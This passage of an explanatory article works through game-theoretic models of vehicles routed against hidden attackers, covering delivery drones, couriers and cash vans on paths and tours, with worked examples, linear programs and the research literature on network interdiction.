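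In both versions, danger near the end of the trip adds more expected delay than danger near the start. If the danger point is at minute 24 instead of 12, the expected times rise to 42 and 60 minutes. The same danger point may be 12 minutes into one route and 20 minutes into another, so the modeller can't give it a single delay d<sub>e</sub>.

Under the 2019 assumptions, the delays from different danger points can't simply be summed either. Suppose there are danger points at minutes 12 and 24 of a 30-minute trip, and each stops half of the drones that reach it. Alone, the first would add 18 minutes and the second 30. Together, they raise the expected time to 96 minutes rather than 78, because the replacement for each drone lost at minute 24 must also get past the danger point at minute 12.

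The expected time also depends on whether a random attacker can change place between attempts. Suppose the attacker is at the minute-12 point with probability 0.5 and otherwise off the route. If the attacker draws a place once and stays there, the expected time is the average of 48 and 30, or 39 minutes. In the 2019 model of random attacks, each drone that reaches the point instead faces a new 25% risk, and the expected time is 30 + (0.25/0.75) × 18 = 36 minutes. Because this is not an average of entries in a table of expected times, the minimax theorem for finite games doesn't apply directly. The 2019 paper treats the problem as a leader-follower game, in which the attacker commits to its probabilities and the operator then picks a route.

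Both drone papers place attacks on nodes instead of edges. A drone can fly between two places in infinitely many ways, but the models need only the order in which it passes the danger points and the shortest flight from each one to the next. The modeller can turn a node into an edge by splitting it into an entrance and an exit. Edges into the node then end at the entrance, edges out of it start at the exit, and a new edge with zero travel time runs from the entrance to the exit. Every route through the node must use this new edge, so attacking the edge has the same effect as attacking the node. If the attacker may attack only nodes, the modeller sets the resources needed to attack any other edge above the attack budget.

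### Counting late deliveries

For many deliveries, a few minutes' delay doesn't matter as long as the parcel arrives on time. In the courier game of Shah and Nagaraja, a successful ambush can disable a vehicle until someone tows it out of the attacker's range. The attacker tries to maximise the number of late deliveries, which are those that miss their planned time by more than a set margin, the delivery window. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (2018) describes a similar goal, in which the attacker maximises the probability that the cost of the shortest path exceeds a threshold.

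With a latest arrival time W, the cost is 1 if the trip takes longer than W and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the probability of being late. This payoff isn't additive, because the harm from one delay depends on the others. If the vehicle has 15 minutes to spare, one 10-minute delay doesn't make it late, but a second does.

Two plans with the same mean delay can then give different results. In the two-stage trip, suppose the vehicle must arrive within 45 minutes, so that it is late only if it is hit at both stages:

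| Operator's plan | Expected trip | Chance of being late if the attacker covers north, then north | Chance of being late if the attacker covers north, then south |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin, stay on one side | 40 minutes | 1/2 | 0 |
| One coin, switch sides halfway | 40 minutes | 0 | 1/2 |
| A new coin at each stage | 40 minutes | 1/4 | 1/4 |

An operator who wants a short average trip can use any of these plans. An operator with a deadline should toss a new coin at each stage, which keeps the chance of being late to at most 1/4 wherever the attacker places two units. The attacker can guarantee a chance of at least 1/4 by also tossing a coin at each stage to choose which road to cover, so the value of the game is 1/4.

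The deadline also changes the attacker's plan. If the vehicle must arrive within 35 minutes, a single hit makes it late, so the attacker should cover both roads of one stage, which makes every trip late. With a 45-minute deadline, the same attack would never make the vehicle late. The payoff table is still finite, so the minimax theorem applies, but computing the payoff now requires the probability of each whole route, not just of each edge.

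Restarts and deadlines can also be combined. In the example with a danger point at minute 12, if the replacement drone flies safely, the delivery takes 30 or 42 minutes and always meets a 45-minute deadline. If every attempt can be hit, the delivery takes 30 minutes half the time, as it would with no attacker, 48 minutes a quarter of the time, 66 minutes an eighth of the time, and so on. Half of the deliveries then miss the deadline.

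### The chance of getting through

When a hit ends the trip, the natural payoff is the probability that the vehicle survives or stays undetected. Let s<sub>e</sub> be the probability of getting through edge e. If the dangers on different edges are independent, the probability of getting through the whole route P is the product

$$S(P) = \prod_{e\in P} s_e .$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, because ln S(P) is the sum of ln s<sub>e</sub> over the edges of P. Because the logarithm is increasing, the route with the best chance of survival is also the one with the smallest total of −ln s<sub>e</sub>. The operator can therefore treat −ln s<sub>e</sub> as the length of edge e and find the best route with any shortest-path method.

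In *Allocating interdiction effort to catch a smuggler*, an example in the documentation of the optimisation package CVXPY, a security team spreads its effort over the edges of an irregular grid of 100 points before a smuggler chooses a path across it. The chance of evasion on an edge is e<sup>−ar</sup>, where r is the effort spent there and a is a constant for that edge. Its logarithm is −ar, which is linear in the effort, so the team can find its best allocation with a linear program. With equal effort on every edge, the smuggler's best path has a 0.63% chance of success. With the best allocation, which may put up to five times the average effort on an edge, the chance is about 30 million times smaller. The length of the best path, which is the sum of ar over its edges, rises only from 5.1 to 22.3. The large reduction in the chance comes from the assumption that doubling the effort on an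 edge squares the chance of evasion.

An attack that lowers the survival probability on edge e from s<sub>e</sub> to s′<sub>e</sub> fits the additive payoff, with normal cost −ln s<sub>e</sub> and added delay ln(s<sub>e</sub>/s′<sub>e</sub>). Černý and colleagues solve their games with additive penalties of 1 for an ordinary road and 3 for a bridge, but report the results as the probability of getting through. A vehicle survives an attack with probability 0.8 on an ordinary road and 0.5 on a bridge. The logarithms of these probabilities are in the ratio 1 to 3.1, close to the 1 to 3 ratio of the penalties.

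The match is exact only for a fixed route against a fixed attack. When the players randomise, the additive payoff gives the average of the logarithm, which isn't the logarithm of the average. Suppose one plan always meets one attacked bridge, and another meets two half the time and none otherwise. Both have an average penalty of 3, but the vehicle gets through 50% of the time under the first plan and 62.5% under the second, where half the trips are safe and a quarter of the others succeed.

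Whether the expected payoff of a random attack can be written as a sum over edges depends on how the positions of the attacker's units are correlated. Suppose a route has two edges, the attacker covers each with probability 0.5, and a covered edge always stops the vehicle.

- If the attacker has one unit and always puts it on one of the two edges, the vehicle never gets through.
- If the attacker decides independently for each edge, the vehicle gets through 25% of the time.
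- If the attacker covers both edges or neither, the vehicle gets through 50% of the time.

The attack probabilities are the same in all three cases. With one unit, the vehicle can't be caught twice, so the chance of detection is exactly the sum of the chances on the separate edges. This is why the smuggling game in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* needs no logarithms. With independent decisions, the product formula is exact if s<sub>e</sub> includes the chance that the attacker isn't there. With a fixed number of units greater than one, neither the sum nor the product is exact in general.

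The difference matters for police checkpoints. One checkpoint is enough to catch someone, so a second on the same route adds nothing, but a sum of probabilities counts both. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, by Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, studies this kind of game and was motivated by checkpoints on Mumbai's roads. An earlier method, RANGER, plans checkpoints from the separate edge probabilities and can produce arbitrarily bad plans for this kind of game.

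### Other choices that change the answer

A zero-sum game requires both sides to measure the same quantity, but this condition can be relaxed slightly. In the additive payoff, the attacker benefits from the vehicle's ordinary travel time as well as from the delays the attacker causes. A real attacker may care only about the delays, but the equilibrium is the same in either case. The attacker can't affect the ordinary travel time, so leaving it out changes none of the attacker's best responses.

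The players' goals can also differ in ways that change the outcome. Shah and Nagaraja call their game zero-sum, but their couriers want short trips and a low chance of ambush, while their attacker wants late deliveries. In the two-stage trip, an operator who minimises average time may stay on one side throughout, since the expected trip is 40 minutes whether or not it switches. An attacker who wants late deliveries will then cover both roads on one side, which makes half of the trips miss the 45-minute deadline instead of a quarter, without raising the operator's average time.

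Another choice is whether the vehicle can change its route after a hit. In the 2019 drone model, the replacement takes the same route as the lost drone. This is sensible if the risks are the same for every attempt, because the operator then faces the same problem again. But if the attacker stays in one place, the operator learns the location from the loss. If a second 30-minute route avoids that point, sending the replacement that way cuts the expected delivery time from 48 minutes to 30 + 0.5 × 18 = 39.

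Rerouting also matters for goods. Suppose one tonne takes the two north roads of the two-stage trip and another takes the two south roads, and the attacker closes the first north road and the second south road. If each tonne must keep to its route, nothing arrives. If the operator has fixed only how much each road can carry, the tonne that reaches the midpoint on the south road can continue on the north road. Bertsimas and colleagues study both versions under randomised attacks that remove Γ edges. They show that fixing a flow for each edge gives the operator at most Γ times the value of fixing a flow for each whole path. The two versions therefore have the same value when the attacker removes only one edge.

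Finally, the modeller has to decide whether an edge that the vehicle uses twice can delay it twice. This rarely matters on a path, because going back over an edge only wastes time, but a delivery van may cross the same bridge on the way out and on the way home. If an attack delays the van by 10 minutes at every crossing, the van loses 20 minutes, but if the attack works only once, it loses 10. For delays at every crossing, the modeller has to replace the edge-use probability in the expected-cost formula with the expected number of uses, which can be more than 1. *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* (2010) does this for an evader who moves through the network at random and may visit an edge several times. For a delay that happens only once, the formula uses the probability of using the edge at least once. The operator can then no longer find a best response by giving each edge a fixed length,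 because the first crossing adds more to the expected cost than the second.

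## What changes when the vehicle must complete a tour?

When a courier or cash van has several stops, the operator can usually choose their order. The operator's pure strategies are then tours instead of paths. The rest of the game can stay the same, with the attacker covering edges in secret and the delays on attacked edges adding up.

Suppose at first that the graph is complete, meaning that every pair of places has its own direct road. With n places, including the depot, it has (n − 1)!/2 tours. The operator has n − 1 choices for the first stop, n − 2 for the next, and so on, and we divide by 2 because a tour uses the same edges in either direction. Four places give 3 tours, ten give 181,440, and twenty give about 61 million billion.

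### Four stops on a square

Put a depot and three customers at the corners of a square. Each side takes 10 minutes and each diagonal takes 14. The attacker has one unit, which adds 24 minutes to the edge it covers. The outer tour goes round the four sides in 40 minutes. Each of the other two tours uses both diagonals and two opposite sides, which takes 48 minutes. With the attack, the trip takes this many minutes:

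| | Attacker covers the north or south side | Attacker covers the east or west side | Attacker covers a diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer tour | 64 | 64 | 40 |
| North and south sides, both diagonals | 72 | 48 | 72 |
| East and west sides, both diagonals | 48 | 72 | 72 |

The three numbers in each column average 61.33, so an operator who takes each tour with probability 1/3 expects a trip of 61.33 minutes whichever edge the attacker covers. The expected time is the same for every edge because each edge belongs to exactly two of the three tours. The vehicle therefore uses the covered edge with probability 2/3, and the attacker adds an average of 16 minutes to the tours' average of 45.33 minutes.

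The attacker can guarantee the same number by attacking each side with probability 2/9 and each diagonal with probability 1/18. This adds 5.33 expected minutes to a side and 1.33 to a diagonal, so each of the six edges takes 15.33 minutes on average. Every tour has four edges, so it takes 61.33 minutes on average, which is the value of the game. The best fixed tour is the outer one, which takes 64 minutes when attacked, so randomising saves 2.67 minutes, or about 4%.

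With a shorter delay, randomising may not help the operator. Suppose that on some days the operator replaces the outer tour with a diagonal tour chosen by coin toss. On those days the driving takes 8 minutes longer, but the vehicle uses any given side only half the time, so an attacker on a side causes half the delay on average. The switch is therefore worthwhile only if the delay exceeds 16 minutes. Otherwise, the operator takes the outer tour every day and the attacker picks one of the four sides at random.

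| Delay | Best fixed tour | Random tours | Chance of attack on each side | Chance of attack on each diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56 | 56 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 24 | 64 | 61.3 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 48 | 88 | 77.3 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 96 | 136 | 109.3 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

If the operator had two separate routes of 40 and 48 minutes, randomising would help as soon as the delay exceeded 8 minutes. In the tour game, the delay must exceed 16 minutes because the diagonal tours still use two of the four sides, so switching to one avoids the attacker only half the time.

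The attacker in the square can hit at least two-thirds of the trips, however long the delay is, because every tour uses four of the six edges. More generally, a tour of n places uses n of the n(n − 1)/2 edges, so an attacker who picks an edge at random hits with probability 2/(n − 1). This probability falls as places are added, to 22% for ten places and about 11% for twenty. If all edges have the same travel time and the same delay, the operator can keep the attacker from doing better than this by choosing among all the tours with equal probability.

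### Finding the best tour against a known attack

As in a path game, each edge has a fixed expected time, c<sub>e</sub> + d<sub>e</sub>q<sub>e</sub>, once the attack probabilities are known. The operator now wants the tour through a given set of places with the smallest total expected time, which is the travelling salesman problem. For example, if the attacker in the square covers each side with probability 1/4, a side takes 10 + 6 = 16 minutes on average and a diagonal still takes 14. The outer tour takes 64 minutes on average and the diagonal tours take 60, so the operator should choose a diagonal tour.

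In a path game the same step is a shortest-path problem, which is much easier. Once a computer has found the quickest way to a junction, it can discard the slower ones. In a tour game it also has to keep track of which stops the vehicle has visited, and each extra stop doubles the number of possible sets of visited stops.

The tour game is NP-hard because the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard, is a special case of it. When the attack budget is zero, the attacker can only do nothing, so the value of the game is the length of the shortest tour.

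Computing the value of the game is at least as hard as finding the length of the shortest tour, even when the attacker can cause delays. Suppose all travel times are whole minutes, the shortest tour takes L minutes, and the attacker can add half a minute to one edge. Every tour takes at least L minutes, and an operator who always drives the shortest tour never takes more than L + 0.5. The value therefore lies between L and L + 0.5, so rounding it down to a whole number gives L.

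Even a nearly shortest tour can be hard to guarantee. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) uses the known result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a tour within about 0.19% of the shortest, even if every distance is 1 or 2. This is a worst-case result, and good software solves many travelling salesman problems with dozens of stops in a reasonable time.

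### Why one linear program is enough for paths but not for tours

A path game in which every edge costs the same to attack needs only one linear program. With one attack unit, the operator chooses a flow of one unit from the start to the destination, with x<sub>e</sub> on edge e, and solves

$$\min_{x,\,z}\; \sum_e c_e x_e + z \quad\text{subject to}\quad d_e x_e \le z \;\text{ for every edge } e .$$

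The number z is the most delay that the attacker can expect to cause. In the two-route example, the best flow puts half a unit on each road, which gives 11 minutes of normal driving and z = 5, or 16 minutes in all. Giving the attacker several equal-cost units adds only one variable for each edge. *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* similarly replaces a program over all paths with a small program over flows, and proves that any way of splitting the best flow into paths is optimal. Černý and colleagues prove that the path game becomes NP-hard if some edges cost more to attack than others, but the difficulty comes from the attacker's problem.

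For tours, the program needs a list of conditions that edge-use probabilities must meet for some random mix of tours to produce them. Two simple conditions are that no probability can exceed 1 and that the probabilities on the edges at each stop must add up to 2, because the vehicle arrives once and leaves once.

These conditions still allow a plan made up of separate loops. *Vehicle Routing Problem with Interdiction* (Xu, 2017) gives an example in which every customer has one edge in and one edge out, but three of the customers form a loop that excludes the depot. Planners rule out such plans with subtour elimination constraints. One form requires the probabilities on the edges between any group of stops and the rest to add up to at least 2, because the vehicle must enter the group and leave it again. There is one such condition for every way of dividing the places into two groups, which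 makes more than half a million for twenty places.

With six or more places, even this is not enough. Suppose three places are in the west and three in the east. Trips within each side take 20 minutes. Each western place has its own eastern partner 10 minutes away, and every other trip between west and east takes 30. Give probability 1 to each of the three short links and 1/2 to each of the six trips within a side. The probabilities at every place add up to 2, every group has at least 2 on its boundary, and the total time is 30 + 60 = 90 minutes. But the shortest real tour takes 100. No choice of tours can produce these probabilities, because the vehicle would have to cross between west and east exactly three times, and every tour crosses an even number of times.

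The set of all achievable probabilities is called the travelling salesman polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the individual tours. Each mixed strategy is a weighted average of the corners. For the square, the polytope is a triangle. Each of the three tours leaves out one pair of opposite edges, so a mixed strategy amounts to choosing how often to leave out each pair. The operator can't use the north side on half the trips and the south side on 90% of them, because every tour uses both sides or neither.

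For larger problems, no short list of conditions is known that describes the convex hull of all tours. Lozano (2017), in *Exact Algorithms for Mixed-Integer Multilevel Programming Problems*, notes that no small dual program is known for the travelling salesman problem. Shortest-path interdiction uses such a program to combine the two players' problems into one, so that method doesn't carry over to tours.

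The operator needs few tours, though. In any finite zero-sum game, a player has an optimal mix with no more pure strategies than the opponent has. With twenty places and one attack unit, the attacker can choose among 190 edges, so the operator needs at most 190 of the 61 million billion tours. Lipton and Young show in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* that a nearly optimal mix needs even fewer, and that this number grows only with the logarithm of the opponent's number of choices. The hard part is finding the right tours, which is the main task of algorithms for large games.

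### Real streets

So far, each edge has been a direct trip between two stops, and no two trips have shared an edge. On a street map, the trip from one stop to the next is a path through many streets, and one street can be part of many trips.

Suppose the depot is on one side of a river and three customers are on the other. In a complete graph, the depot has three edges and a tour uses two of them, so an attacker who picks one of the three at random hits the vehicle with probability 2/3. If each hit causes a 24-minute delay, the expected delay is 16 minutes. But if all three trips from the depot cross the same bridge, an attacker on the bridge hits the vehicle twice on every tour and adds 48 minutes. The complete graph would therefore underestimate the delay by a factor of three.

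A second, identical bridge halves the delay, but the operator's best route depends on whether an attack can delay the vehicle more than once. If every crossing counts, the operator can go out over one bridge and return over the other, which always adds 24 minutes. The operator can't lower the average by randomising, because an attacker who chooses the bridge by coin toss adds 24 minutes on average to any plan. If the delay happens only once, the operator should pick a bridge at random and use it in both directions, which adds only 12 minutes on average.

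The same reasoning applies to any set of streets that separates some of the stops from the depot. A tour must cross such a set at least twice, whereas a path may cross it only once. If the set has r streets and each crossing of an attacked street adds d minutes, an attacker who picks one of the r streets at random adds at least 2d/r minutes on average, compared with d/r for a path. A customer on a street open at both ends has r = 2, so an attacker nearby can delay the vehicle by d minutes on average, however the operator randomises its route. For a customer on a dead-end street, r = 1 and the average delay is 2d.

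Modellers often avoid this by assuming that an attacker can't operate close to the stops. Duyckaerts and colleagues treat the depot and the banks as safe, and in some of their tests an ambush is more likely to succeed farther away from them. Joseph's path model includes a similar assumption about the two ends of a trip. The assumption has a larger effect in a tour model, because every stop is an end of two trips.

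If every crossing of an attacked street counts, the operator can find the best response to known attack probabilities in three steps:

1. Add the expected delay to the travel time of each street.
2. Find the quickest path between every pair of stops.
3. Solve the travelling salesman problem with these path times as distances.

The resulting route may use a street twice or pass the same junction several times. The distances depend on the attack, so the operator has to recalculate the table whenever the attack probabilities change.

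The order of the stops makes the problem hard, and the size of the street map matters much less. If the order is fixed, Duyckaerts and colleagues plan the random route with a single linear program. They make one copy of the street map for each leg, join each copy to the next at the bank where the leg ends, and send one unit of flow through all the copies. The robber's gain from an ambush at a junction is calculated from the total flow through all copies of that junction. To keep the program linear, this calculation treats passing the junction on different legs as mutually exclusive events, although a van might pass it twice.

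Their rounds rarely have more than six banks, so there are usually at most 6! = 720 orders, and they solve the program for each one. They then choose the order at random, with higher probabilities for orders that give the robber less. They acknowledge that their formula for these probabilities only approximates the best mix. A related paper, *Ambush avoidance in Vehicle Routing for valuable delivery*, finds the probabilities by treating the choice of order as a separate game.

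Duyckaerts and colleagues tested the method on Joseph's map of Cambridge with three to six banks, and no run took more than two minutes on a laptop. When ambushes were equally likely to succeed everywhere, an average of 72 of the 91 streets had some chance of being on the van's route, and about 27 of the 50 junctions were equally good for the robber. The robber's expected payoff ranged from 0.333 to 0.376. When success depended on the distance from the depot and the banks, the payoff ranged more widely, from 0.262 to 0.504.

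A single program can also cover all the orders if the planner copies the map once for every set of stops the vehicle may already have visited. Six banks require 64 copies, which is manageable, but twenty stops require more than a million.

For deliveries to many places, Černý and colleagues suggest computing the delivery plan first, possibly with a rough model of the attacker, and then solving a path game for each trip. This is practical, but a fixed order can leave the operator worse off. In the square, an operator who always visits the corners in the same order can randomise only by taking detours, such as reaching the next corner by way of a third. A detour avoids one side but uses another side and a diagonal, so it doesn't help, and the expected trip time stays at 64 minutes.

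All of these models also assume that the attacker knows where the vehicle has to stop. In the courier game of Shah and Nagaraja, the attacker knows the road map but not the delivery schedule. This gives the operator some protection even without randomising, at least until the attacker works out who the regular customers are.

### When the operator sees the attack before choosing a tour

Most research on attacks against tours uses the leader-follower order of play. In the square, an attack the operator can see does much less damage than a hidden one. If the attacker covers a diagonal, the operator takes the outer tour in 40 minutes. If the attacker covers a side, the operator avoids it with a diagonal tour that takes 48 minutes, so the attacker covers a side. The trip takes 61.33 minutes when neither player sees the other's choice and 64 when the attacker sees the tour. Hiding the attack therefore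 gains the attacker 13.33 minutes, while hiding the tour saves the operator only 2.67.

Lozano, Smith and Kurz (2017), in *Solving the traveling salesman problem with interdiction and fortification*, add a step at the beginning. The operator first protects some edges, the attacker then attacks unprotected ones, and the operator finally chooses a tour. Lozano's dissertation writes the problem as

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{x}\;\min_{\text{tours } T}\;\sum_{e\in T}\left(c_e + d_e x_e\right),$$

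where w marks the protected edges and x the attacked ones. One of his examples is a relief organisation that strengthens bridges or stations ferries before an earthquake. The attacker here represents the worst case, as it did for Bell's freight carriers. Protection may have no effect until there is enough of it. In the square, protecting three of the four sides doesn't help at all, because the attacker covers the fourth and the trip still takes 48 minutes. With all four sides protected, it takes 40.

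Lozano's method resembles Israeli and Wood's, but it keeps a list of tours instead of paths and solves a travelling salesman problem instead of a shortest-path problem. If an attack leaves the operator no tour shorter than the best result found so far, any better protection plan must protect at least one of the edges attacked. The tours on the starting list should share few edges, since otherwise the attacker can hit many of them at once.

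The tests used ten standard networks with 17 to 96 stops and ten random sets of delays for each. With three protected and three attacked edges, the fastest version of the method took 7 seconds on average for 29 stops and about 2 minutes for 96. With four protected and five attacked edges, it solved every problem within four hours except one with 96 stops. The Lin–Kernighan heuristic, a quick method that improves a tour by exchanging some of its edges, can replace the exact tour calculation. On the five networks where both directions of an edge take the same time, the heuristic gave the correct answer for every problem that the exact method solved.

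The attacks did little damage in these tests. On a network with 76 stops and four protected edges, the tour length rose from 547 to 563, or 3%, when the number of attacks rose from two to six. On the network with 29 stops and four attacks, the average tour rose 4%, from 1,686 when the delay on an edge was at most its normal length to 1,759 when the delay could be up to ten times the longest distance in the network. These networks are complete graphs with hundreds or thousands of edges, so an operator who can see four attacks can easily drive around them. The tests therefore give little evidence about sparse networks, such as the roads of a town with two bridges.

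Another line of research looks for fast methods with a guarantee. In metric-TSP interdiction, the attacker removes edges within a budget, and the operator then takes the shortest closed route that visits every place, with repeated edges allowed. "Metric" means that in the original network no detour is shorter than the direct edge. The methods compare the tour with the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges connecting all the places. Any such route contains a spanning tree, so it is at least as long as the minimum one. Driving every edge of the tree once in each direction visits every place, so the shortest route is at most twice as long as the tree.

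Suppose a method finds an attack R on the tree that achieves at least 1/α of the best possible tree length, and let R* be the best attack on the tour. Then

$$\text{tour}(R)\;\ge\;\text{tree}(R)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\text{tree}(R^*)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2\alpha}\,\text{tour}(R^*).$$

An approximation factor of α for trees therefore gives a factor of 2α for tours, without solving any travelling salesman problem. Zenklusen (2015), in *An O(1)-Approximation for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction*, proved a factor of 14 for trees, which gives 28 for tours. Linhares and Swamy (2017), in *Improved Algorithms for MST and Metric-TSP Interdiction*, lowered the factor for tours to 8, and Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Two (2+ε)-Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction*, lowered it to just over 4. Luo and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity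 theory, no fast method can get the factor for trees below 2, but this result doesn't determine how far the factor for tours can fall.

A factor of 4 is a weak guarantee for small attacks. If no attack within the budget can make the tour four times as long, the attacker can meet the guarantee by doing nothing. The tree is also a rough guide to which attacks lengthen the tour most. In the square, the shortest tree consists of three sides and takes 30 minutes, and it still takes 30 minutes after the attacker removes any single edge. The tree's length therefore doesn't distinguish removing a side, which lengthens the tour from 40 to 48 minutes, from removing a diagonal, which doesn't lengthen it.

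In *Competing for the most profitable tour* (2024), the follower's tour is meant to earn a profit, and a leader tries to spoil the most profitable one. Xu's vehicle routing problem has no attacker. Each road has a known probability of stopping the vehicle and destroying its load. These probabilities don't depend on the operator's choices, so the operator has no need to randomise.

In Xu's model, the operator plans to send enough supplies on average over many trips. The direction of a tour matters because the vehicle is less likely to reach later stops. If each leg succeeds with probability 0.9, the vehicle reaches the first stop 90% of the time but the third only 73% of the time, so the operator has to send 13.7 tonnes to deliver 10 to the third stop on average. A longer route can also be safer. Two roads in a row that each have a 90% chance of success together succeed 81% of the time, which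 is better than a direct road with a 50% chance. Xu proves that this problem is NP-hard too, and compares fast approximate methods with the optimal plans found by brute force on small networks, including some with five or six places.

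## How should an attacker divide several resources among the edges?

In the square, an attacker with one unit had six choices, one for each edge. With k units on m edges, and at most one unit to an edge, the number of pure strategies is

$$\binom{m}{k}=\frac{m!}{k!\,(m-k)!}.$$

A network of 20 places with a direct road between every pair has 190 edges, and Jain and colleagues count about 2 billion ways to place five units on those edges. On a street map of southern Mumbai with 252 junctions, they count about 10 billion ways to place four checkpoints. A payoff table with a column for every placement would be far too large, but when delays add up, the attacker needs only one number for each edge.

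### One probability for each edge

For each edge, the attacker needs only the attack probability q<sub>e</sub>, because two plans with the same attack probabilities are equally good against every operator. Each probability must lie between 0 and 1, and the probabilities must add up to k, because the attacker covers exactly k edges every day.

Any list of probabilities that meets these conditions also comes from some real plan. *Inspection Game with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities* uses this fact for an attacker who picks several parts of a system, and gives the set of all such lists its usual name, the capped simplex. The attacker can draw the sets by systematic sampling, a method from survey statistics that Hartley and Rao (1962) analysed in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement*. Statistical offices face the same problem when they choose municipalities for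 a survey with probabilities proportional to population, an example that van Berkel and Vondenhoff (2026) give in *Exact and approximation formulas for second-order inclusion probabilities in randomized systematic sampling*. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. List the edges in any order and give each one a stretch of a line as long as its attack probability. The stretches, laid end to end, run from 0 to k.
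2. Draw a random number b between 0 and 1.
3. Cover the edges whose stretches contain the points b, b + 1, and so on up to b + k − 1.

The points are 1 apart and no stretch is longer than 1, so no edge gets two units. As b runs from 0 to 1, the points pass over the whole line exactly once, so the chance that one of them lands on a given stretch equals that stretch's length.

Take the square with two units. As shown below, the attacker's best plan covers each side with probability 7/18 and each diagonal with probability 4/18, which adds up to 2. Counting in eighteenths, each side takes up seven positions on the line and each diagonal four, 36 in all. The attacker draws a whole number from 1 to 18 and covers the edge at that position and the edge 18 positions later. If the order is north, east, south, west and then the two diagonals, the draws give:

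| Number drawn | Edges covered |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | North and south sides |
| 4–7 | North and west sides |
| 8–10 | East and west sides |
| 11–14 | East side and first diagonal |
| 15–18 | South side and second diagonal |

The attacker chooses each side for seven of the 18 numbers and each diagonal for four, as planned, and uses only five of the 15 possible pairs. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, point out that the method needs at most one more set than there are edges. For five units on 190 edges, that is at most 191 of the 2 billion possible sets. They call the method comb sampling and take it from Tsai, Yin and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Security*, which deals with guards on a road network.

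A simpler method is to draw each unit independently, choosing edge e with probability q<sub>e</sub>/k. Two units may then land on the same edge, where the second adds nothing. *Strategic Security Placement in Network Domains with Applications to Transit Security* (Tsai, Yin and colleagues) studies this method for patrols on the Seoul subway and proves that it achieves at least a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/k)<sup>k</sup> of the best result. This guarantee is 75% with two units and more than 63% with any number, so systematic sampling is worth the small extra effort.

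### The best response, and what another unit adds

If the attacker knows the route plan, a unit on edge e adds d<sub>e</sub>x<sub>e</sub> minutes on average, where d<sub>e</sub> is the delay and x<sub>e</sub> is the chance that the vehicle uses the edge. The attacker's best response is to cover the k edges where this product is largest.

The operator therefore wants to keep the sum of the k largest products small. In a path game this takes one linear program:

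$$\min_{x,z,w}\;\sum_e c_e x_e + kz + \sum_e w_e \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_e \ge d_e x_e - z,\;\; w_e \ge 0 .$$

Here z is a cut-off and w<sub>e</sub> is the amount by which an edge's product exceeds it. When z equals the kth largest product, kz plus the excesses equals the sum of the k largest products, which is the minimum over all z. For tours the program has the same form, but the operator still has no short list of conditions on x.

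At equilibrium, the attacker always covers edges whose product is above the cut-off, never covers those whose product is below it, and randomises only among those exactly at the cut-off.

Suppose that in the two-route example, where A takes 10 minutes and B takes 12, both routes start with the same bridge, which takes negligible time to cross. An attack adds 10 minutes on the bridge or on either road. With one unit, the attacker covers the bridge every day, the operator takes A, and the trip takes 20 minutes. With two units, the attacker keeps one on the bridge and uses the other on the roads as in the original example, so the average trip takes 26 minutes. With three, the attacker covers the bridge and both roads, and the trip takes 30 minutes. The first unit adds 10 minutes, the second 6 and the third 4.

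An extra unit never increases the expected time by more than the one before it. If the best attack probabilities for one unit and for three are averaged edge by edge, the averages add up to 2 and none exceeds 1, so an attacker with two units can produce them by systematic sampling. Against any route, this plan gives an expected time at least halfway between the values for one unit and three. The same argument works for any number of units, and for tours as well as paths.

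### Tours with equal and unequal edges

Take a complete graph of n places, including the depot, in which every edge takes t minutes and an attack adds d. If the operator picks one of the tours with equal probability, the vehicle uses any given edge with probability 2/(n − 1), as in the game with one unit. Wherever the attacker puts the k units, they add 2kd/(n − 1) minutes on average. The attacker, for their part, covers every edge with the same probability, 2k/(n(n − 1)). A tour has n edges, so its expected delay is again 2kd/(n − 1). Each side can guarantee the same number, which makes the value of the game

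$$nt+\frac{2kd}{n-1}.$$

With 20 places, 5 minutes per edge, a 15-minute delay and five units, the value is 107.9 minutes. An operator who always drove the same tour would take 175 minutes, because the attacker would put all five units on it. If k is at most n, randomising cuts the delay to 2/(n − 1) of the delay on a fixed tour, which is about a tenth here.

In the square, the sides take 10 minutes, the diagonals take 14, and an attack adds 24. If the operator takes each of the three tours a third of the time, each unit adds an average of 16 minutes, whichever edge it attacks. The expected trip takes 61.33 minutes with one unit and 77.33 with two.

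The attacker can guarantee an average tour time of 77.33 minutes by making all the edges equally slow on average. Without an attack, a diagonal takes 4 minutes longer than a side, so a side needs 4 more minutes of expected delay. Its attack probability must therefore be 4/24 = 1/6 higher. The probabilities for the four sides and two diagonals must add up to 2, so they are 7/18 for each side and 4/18 for each diagonal. Every edge then takes 19.33 minutes on average, and every tour has four edges, for a total of 77.33 minutes.

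The best fixed tour is still the outer one, which takes 40 + 48 = 88 minutes when the attacker puts both units on it. Randomising now saves 10.67 minutes, or 12%, compared with 4% against a single unit. It is also worthwhile at shorter delays, because switching to a diagonal tour chosen by coin toss still adds 8 minutes of driving but saves kd/2 minutes when k units are on the sides, so the delay d only has to exceed 16/k.

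| Units | Best fixed tour | Random tours | Delay above which randomising pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 61.3 | 16 |
| 2 | 88 | 77.3 | 8 |
| 3 | 112 | 93.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 136 | 109.3 | 4 |

Randomising stops helping once the attacker has enough units. With six, the attacker covers every edge, and the operator does best to drive the outer tour every day, which takes 136 minutes.

### When some edges cost more to attack

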